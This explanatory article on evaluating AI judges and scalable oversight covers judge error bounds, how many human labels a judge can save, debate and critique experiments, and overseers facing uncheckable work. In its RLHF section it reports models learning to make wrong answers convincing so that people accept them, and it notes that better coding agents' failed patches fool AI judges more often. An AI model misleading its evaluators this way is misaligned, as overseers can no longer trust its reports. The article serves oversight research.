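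Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and every model it grades gets those 84 right plus some of the other 16. On those 16, the judge gives a model credit only for making the same mistake as the judge.

| Model's true score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 89% |
| 100% | 84% |

The ranking is exactly reversed. Real models' errors overlap less neatly, and the ranking is usually less distorted. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate, graded the ten best models of July 2024, it changed their order considerably but didn't reverse it.

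Dorner and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a judge whose verdicts are right a fraction r of the time can misestimate a model's score by 1 − r in either direction. Without further assumptions, we can trust its ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). That gap is 32 percentage points for a judge that is right 84% of the time and 2 points for one that is right 99%.

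In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how much judges' errors vary in practice. The study covers 35 AI coding agents that had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. AI judges read the description of each problem and the proposed fix, but didn't see whether the fix had passed the project's tests.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Working patches rejected (median agent) |
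|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges were more likely to accept a bad patch if it came from a better agent. When Li compared failed patches for the same problem, the judges' false acceptance rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the worse half. The same pattern appeared in eight agents built on different software. The tests sometimes reject a good patch, so some of these "false" acceptances may have been correct.

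The judges still ranked the 35 agents roughly in the right order. They were less reliable at deciding whether a new version is better than the last, which is the decision developers usually face. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions. In eight of these 60 comparisons, the judge found a significant improvement that the tests couldn't establish, and in three it missed a significant improvement that the tests could establish. One new version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower than its predecessor's, but GPT-5 mini put it 8.0 points ahead and GPT-6 Sol put it 9.6 points ahead. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse.

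Correcting for a judge's known error rates, as Jain and colleagues did with student feedback, can make comparisons between versions less accurate when those rates differ between the versions. When Li adjusted the new version's score using error rates measured on the old version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. To correct a judge's scores for a new model, developers therefore need human labels or test results for some of that model's own outputs.

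### How many human labels a judge can save

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's outputs are right. People label a small number of outputs, and an AI judge gives verdicts on those and on many more. A simple way to combine them is

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled ones,

where labels and verdicts are 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong". The second average corrects the judge's bias, whatever it is. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can do better than a weighted version of this one. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it makes each human label worth at most

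1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case ρ² is at most 1/2, so the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. To see why, let A, B, C and D be the shares of outputs of each kind:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
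|---|---|---|
| Output is right | A | B |
| Output is wrong | C | D |

The model is right A + B of the time and the judge A + D. If the judge is right no more often than the model, D is at most B, which means that at least half of the outputs the judge rejects are actually right. For a table like this,

ρ² = (AD − BC)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)].

If the judge's verdicts are positively correlated with the truth, the numerator is at most (AD)². The denominator is at least A × D × A × 2D, or 2(AD)², because B is at least D. So ρ² can't exceed 1/2. A similar argument covers negative correlations.

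For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects all of its mistakes plus an equal number of right answers. Then A is 0.8, B and D are 0.1, and C is zero. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so 100 human labels with the judge are worth 180 without it, which means the judge can't save half of the labels even though it never accepts a wrong answer.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts was often well below a factor of two, and exceeded it only when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities helped a little. The limit is also higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, and a judge that makes half as many could make each label as useful as up to four. Large savings in labels are therefore possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised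 judge.

A judge usually saves fewer labels when comparing two versions of the same agent. The versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ. With 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the uncertainty in Li's coding comparisons by only 5%, about as much as 11% more labels would have.

### People who can't check the answer

Researchers can put people in an overseer's position by withholding information they need. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The person acting as judge hasn't read the story and has to rely on others who have.

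Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* that showing people one argument for each of two answers didn't improve their accuracy. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had two people who had read a story argue for opposite answers to a question about it and quote passages from the text. They compared this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

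| | Judges | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Wrong answer chosen with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (consultancy) | 84% | 16% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% | 12% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker AI models | 48% (no help) | 76% | 24% |

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This supports the central argument for debate, that exposing a lie is easier than defending it when both debaters are skilled.

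Part of debate's benefit may come from letting the judge see quotations from a hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. But it was clearly better than giving the judge no help only when the judge couldn't see the text. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge lacked skill rather than information.

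A more recent experiment suggests that debate works better than consultancy for people with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views.

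Written critiques are a simpler form of help. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that AI critics caught more errors in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported errors that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real errors. Counting the flaws people find is not enough, because a critique can also lead them to reject good work.

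### Training on human approval

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would argue for the wrong answer. A model may also learn to make wrong answers convincing even if no one intends it to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of, or that a reward model predicts they will approve of. This rewards the model for being right, but also for mistakes that people don't notice.

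Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to QuALITY questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on programming.

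Approval ratings would hide this problem. Suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after training, and people accept 90% of the right ones. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 64%, their approval rating rises from 65% to 77%. A developer would see a 12-point improvement, even though the model was no more accurate and the accuracy of the people judging it had fallen from 75% to 63%.

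The strict time limit makes the experiment most relevant to hurried reviewers. People with more time, or with tools for running the code, might have noticed more of the errors.

Newer evidence from AI judges fits part of this account. In Li's study of coding agents, better agents' failures were harder to recognise, though this may be because more capable agents make subtler mistakes, not because of training on approval. Li also randomly added the agent's own final message to what the judge saw, to test whether these messages persuaded judges to accept bad patches. They did not significantly increase false acceptance, so whatever made those patches convincing was probably in the code itself.

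### When nobody has the answer

Researchers can score all these tests because somebody knows the right answer. We need overseers most when nobody knows it, for example to decide whether a long research plan is sound or whether a large program contains a flaw that no test would reveal. An overseer that scores high on JudgeBench may not judge such cases well.

One reason for doubt is that a judge can often do well on checkable problems by solving them itself. Tan and colleagues found that models were about as good at judging answers as at producing them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs of answers correctly. The large improvement since then may therefore have come mainly from models getting better at mathematics, logic and programming, which wouldn't help a judge assess work it couldn't do itself.

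Models that judge a kind of problem well don't always solve it well, though. GPT-4o scored higher at judging mathematics than at solving it (75% against 59%), but lower at judging programming than at solving it (60% against 74%). Chance affects the two scores differently, so the exact gaps mean little, but whether a model judges better than it solves clearly depends on the kind of work.

Judges also do worse when they have less to check an answer against. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges assess AI agents that use software tools. As the tasks got harder, the judges' agreement with the reference labels fell about 1.5 times as fast without a reference answer as with one. When judges had no reference answer on the hardest tasks, every judge, strong or weak, agreed with the labels 77–82% of the time.

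Li, Miao and colleagues saw a steeper drop when they asked three AI judges to find false statements in general prose without any source to check. The judges agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, close to chance, yet their average confidence was 91–96%. Some labels may have been wrong, since people also find such statements hard to check. But a system that escalated only the cases where these judges reported low confidence would have missed many errors.

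Even on checkable tasks, a reward model with a good test score may not be useful. Malik and colleagues found that 113 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers. When they used some of the models for RLHF, the worst ones could be identified from their scores, but the scores were a poor guide to the rest. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with those models.

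The best reply to the doubt about uncheckable cases is that researchers can reproduce the gap between overseer and AI on questions with checkable answers. They can ask people who lack expertise to oversee a model on questions that experts can answer, and have the experts mark the results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could question an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant alone or people without it. If a method repeatedly works across such gaps, there is some reason to expect it to work across larger ones. But experts can recognise only the kinds of mistakes they already understand, and a more capable model might make others.

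Failures on checkable cases are easier to interpret than successes. An overseer who accepts 40% of faulty patches when tests could have exposed them is unlikely to be more reliable when there are no tests. Developers can therefore use checkable cases to rule out bad overseers, though passing them isn't enough to approve an overseer.

Some answers can be checked, but doing so is slow or expensive. A company could take a small random sample of the outputs its overseer approved and have specialists spend weeks on each one, or wait to see which ones fail. If 100 independent checks found no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors among approved outputs was below about 3%. That could be reassuring for routine work, but it wouldn't be enough where a single error could be catastrophic. The checks also wouldn't reveal errors that the specialists missed too.
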